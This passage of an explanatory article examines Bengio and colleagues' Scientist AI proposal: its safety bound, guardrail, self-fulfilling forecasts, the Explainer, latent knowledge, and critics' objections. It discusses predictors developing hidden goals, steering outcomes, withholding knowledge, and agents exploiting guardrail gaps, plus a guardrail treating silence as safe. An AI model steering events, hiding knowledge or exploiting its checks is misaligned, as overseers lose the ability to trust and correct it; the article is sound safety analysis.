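Small increases can add up. If ten answers each added 0.41 to the log-odds of harm, the chance of harm would rise from 1% to about 38%, even though the guardrail had passed every one. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that the exact posterior's guarded answers would together stay below a limit, A_safe. They acknowledge that the rule for single answers doesn't guarantee this.

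The guardrail also treats silence as the safe choice. That makes sense when somebody asks how to build a bomb. But if a government asks whether a dam will hold and gets no answer, it may not evacuate the people in the valley below. Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

### How the safety bound works

Q will never match P_n exactly, and its errors might combine to let something harmful through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its guarded answers together would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than A_safe compared with publishing nothing. They judge this by the posterior, so a danger that there is no evidence of in the data doesn't count.

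Their main theorem concerns the predictor that exists at any given step of training:

chance that it is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define the two terms, imagine sorting a huge collection of untrained, randomly initialised networks into narrow bands according to their loss.

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

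Suppose, using invented figures, that at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and that training multiplies this share by at most 50. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most 50 × 0.000001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. If training could multiply the share by a million, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. Bengio and colleagues have measured neither quantity, and they say neither can be directly computed in practice.

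The proof is that the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, so the average over all bands is too. The dispute is over whether C_bad and R_shell are small.

For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In their example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

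The paper says that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But if the errors are not independent, the number could be very different. A network that had learned one false belief, such as that some kind of reply is harmless, might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If 1% of predictors held that belief, 1% would be dangerous. The paper acknowledges a similar problem, that dangerous predictors may be much more common if the harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalizes.

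The argument for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal favoring dangerous predictors. They could still become more common by accident if the properties that make a network easy to train also tend to make it dangerous. Removing the reward for steering therefore rules out only one of the possible causes of a large C_bad.

Researchers could try to refute the claim by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Bengio and colleagues note that finding many would be evidence against a small R_shell, but a search that found none would not prove that R_shell is small. Untrained networks are almost never accurate, so researchers would struggle to collect a random sample from the low-loss bands that matter most.

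The paper gives a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, Q approaches P_n, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior's guarded answers. The theorem is meant to extend that safety to training that stops earlier, as all real training does.

### Who chooses between forecasts that would all come true?

For a self-fulfilling forecast, the scaffold treats the published answer as an intervention, a value that somebody sets from outside. In the first fuel town, it can ask the Predictor how likely a shortage would be if the town announced 50%, 60% or 82%. The correct answers are 55%, 60% and 71%. Each question has a single correct answer, so the Predictor has nothing to choose between. The scaffold then announces 60%, the only figure that equals the probability of a shortage after the town announces it.

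The Predictor has to predict how readers would react, even to announcements that nobody has made. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small practice cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. People's reactions to a trusted forecaster during a bank panic may be hard to infer from such cases.

The bank example has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The scaffold must choose among them, and Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people have audited, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. If its designers have listed a bank failure as a harm, the scaffold will publish 10%. An oracle that maximised its logarithmic score would have favoured the run. Using a written rule is an improvement because an auditor can read it and object to it.

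Somebody still has to write the rule, and the rule favors some futures over others. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to people and call it a very difficult normative question. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should decide how much risk to accept. He would like a coalition of governments to share control of advanced AI, but that is a political proposal, and the design would work the same way for a single company that wrote its own criteria.

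His example shows how hard this could be. If voters trusted an AI enough, it could name either candidate as the winner of an election and be right. Each candidate's supporters might regard the other's victory as the greater harm, so a rule that minimises harm would have to favour one candidate. The scaffold could instead publish nothing, or report that either forecast would come true. Both would leave more of the decision to voters, though a company that sells forecasts may not want to do either.

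Sometimes no forecast matches the outcome that follows from publishing it. Bengio and colleagues say the scaffold can then publish one with roughly the smallest mismatch. In the intensive care unit, patients get extra care only if the forecast risk of death is above 70%. Their death rate is 20% with the extra care and 90% without it. A forecast of exactly 70% therefore misses by 20 points, while any lower forecast misses by more than 20 and any higher one by more than 50. The rule picks 70%, so the patients don't get the extra care.

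The score-maximising model made the same forecast. The guardrail would stop that forecast only if the designers had listed these deaths as a harm and the staff would otherwise have provided the care. The scaffold could avoid the problem by asking for the chance of death with and without the care. An auditor who checked only whether the rule was explicit might not notice that both estimates are needed.

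### What the Explainer adds to a justification

The Explainer, a second trained component, proposes statements that might help answer a question. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system combines these probabilities into its answer. It can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results.

For example, suppose that the health department asks whether hospital admissions will exceed 500 next week. The Explainer proposes the statement "an unfamiliar infection is spreading", and the Predictor gives it a 30% chance. It also gives a chance of more than 500 admissions of 80% if the statement is true and 20% if it is false. The answer is

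0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, or 38%.

If a laboratory then confirms the infection, the department can see that the forecast should rise to 80%. These numbers are again invented.

An ordinary oracle can attach a persuasive rationale to almost any answer. The system Bengio and colleagues propose derives its answer from the probabilities it states. Training favours statements that help to predict the recorded data and penalizes inconsistent probabilities. The loss doesn't include readers' approval, so training doesn't reward the system for learning which reasons they find convincing, a substantial advantage over chatbots trained on users' ratings.

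The explanation is still incomplete. It doesn't show why the network assigned 80% rather than 60% to the second step. The Explainer proposes only a small set of statements and could leave out one that the department would want to check. Statements of a given kind can also improve accuracy on average but contribute little to a particular answer. The design even allows the Predictor to answer without using the Explainer.

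A network may also contain knowledge that it doesn't report. Researchers call the task of getting it to do so "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution, for beliefs that the system can express in language. They concede that the network could contain other beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's statements. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, Bengio accepts that the system may withhold knowledge but argues that it won't lie. If a government asks about a dam and gets an unexplained probability of 50%, when the network contains good evidence of a leak, that answer could be almost as bad as a lie.

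Bengio and colleagues reply that their safety argument doesn't need a full solution. They argue that a hidden goal would either show up in the explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which the loss penalizes and the bound covers. The strength of this reply depends on how well one can argue that C_bad and R_shell are small.

In the bank example, where true reasons could support either forecast, the scaffold can provide a more useful justification than the Explainer can. It could list the forecasts it found that would come true and state the rule it used to choose between them. The newspaper's editors would still need to check that it hadn't missed any such forecasts.

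### Mistakes, misuse, other predictors and agents

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the argument addresses only the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals, not isolated honest mistakes. A mistaken prediction that a dam will hold would be just as deadly as a deliberately false one.

It also does not cover misuse. Whoever runs the scaffold could remove the guardrail or write criteria that serve only their own interests. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the latter.

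Bengio and colleagues also limit the theorem to a single Predictor. Suppose two newspapers each publish a forecast for the same bank. Each newspaper's scaffold may find a forecast that would come true if it were the only one published, but depositors will read both. The scaffolds might keep revising their forecasts in response to each other, or settle on a run that neither set of criteria would have allowed. Bengio and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

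It also excludes agents built on top of the Predictor, although a scaffold could turn the Predictor into an agent as easily as it could any other oracle. Bengio intends to build such an agent because customers want one. He told 80,000 Hours that training the agent's planner and guardrail together would keep the planner from exploiting questions on which the guardrail is unreliable, and that similar mathematics would give similar guarantees. The June paper does not prove this. Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one safeguard among several, alongside limits on an agent's access, independent checks and human approval for some decisions.

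### When earlier answers enter the data

The dataset stays fixed during a training run, so nothing the Predictor causes later can affect that run. But people will eventually want a newer model, and Bengio and colleagues allow its larger dataset to include the consequences of earlier answers as ordinary observations.

This doesn't have to reward steering. If the first fuel town announces 60% and then runs out of fuel, the new record can include both the announcement and the shortage, so the next Predictor has to account for them together. That is safer than recording only the shortage, which could make the town look naturally prone to shortages. However, if the town has only ever announced 60%, the records will contain little evidence about what would happen after an announcement of 30%.

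The problem returns if people choose between successive models by how well their forecasts turned out in use. The ban on consequence-dependent selection clearly applies to choosing between saved versions of a model within a training run. It also has to apply when a company decides which design to train next, but it doesn't bind customers who switch to the forecaster with the best record. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, this kind of selection brought out an incentive that the learners' own training had given no weight. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer events, and their theorem doesn't protect against anyone doing so.

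Frequent updates would make the ban harder to enforce. Bengio expects developers to retrain the system or fine-tune it (train the existing network further) as new observations arrive, and perhaps eventually to use methods that let it learn continually. A company that updated its model every night could no longer treat the effects of deployment as a problem for a distant training run. It would have to compare candidate models on the same records at every update.

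### Criticism and plans for tests

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post on the general proposal, argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI and that the method falls short in practice and in theory. It also questions the idea of an AI that can predict the world but cannot model itself. The 2026 paper at least partly answers this objection, because its Predictor represents its own published answers and their effects. Bengio and colleagues reply to the broader criticism that any agency would be in the scaffold, where people can inspect it, and that the system can handle approximation errors by widening its safety margins or refusing to answer.

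Another objection is that a predictor that cannot run experiments will learn less than an agent. Bengio answered in the 80,000 Hours interview that a good predictor can estimate how informative an experiment would be, and that a separate system could then carry it out under the guardrail. Bengio also believes the design would be more capable than current models. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this because companies would already be investing in the design if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods.

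Wiblin reports a more practical criticism, that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. When he recorded the interview in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, while Bengio thought a full-scale model would cost billions. Bengio argued that a smaller predictor could be useful sooner as a guardrail for other companies' agents.

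The June paper is theoretical, and LawZero presents its experiments as proposals. Bengio described two kinds to 80,000 Hours. One would train small models, with fewer than about ten billion parameters, from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether it becomes less deceptive as training continues. Fine-tuning is cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to models trained from scratch.

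He did mention one early finding, about measuring ability rather than about honesty. Even a little fine-tuning on anything lowered most open models' scores on standard tests of ability, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. LawZero would therefore need another way to tell whether its own training had made a model less capable.
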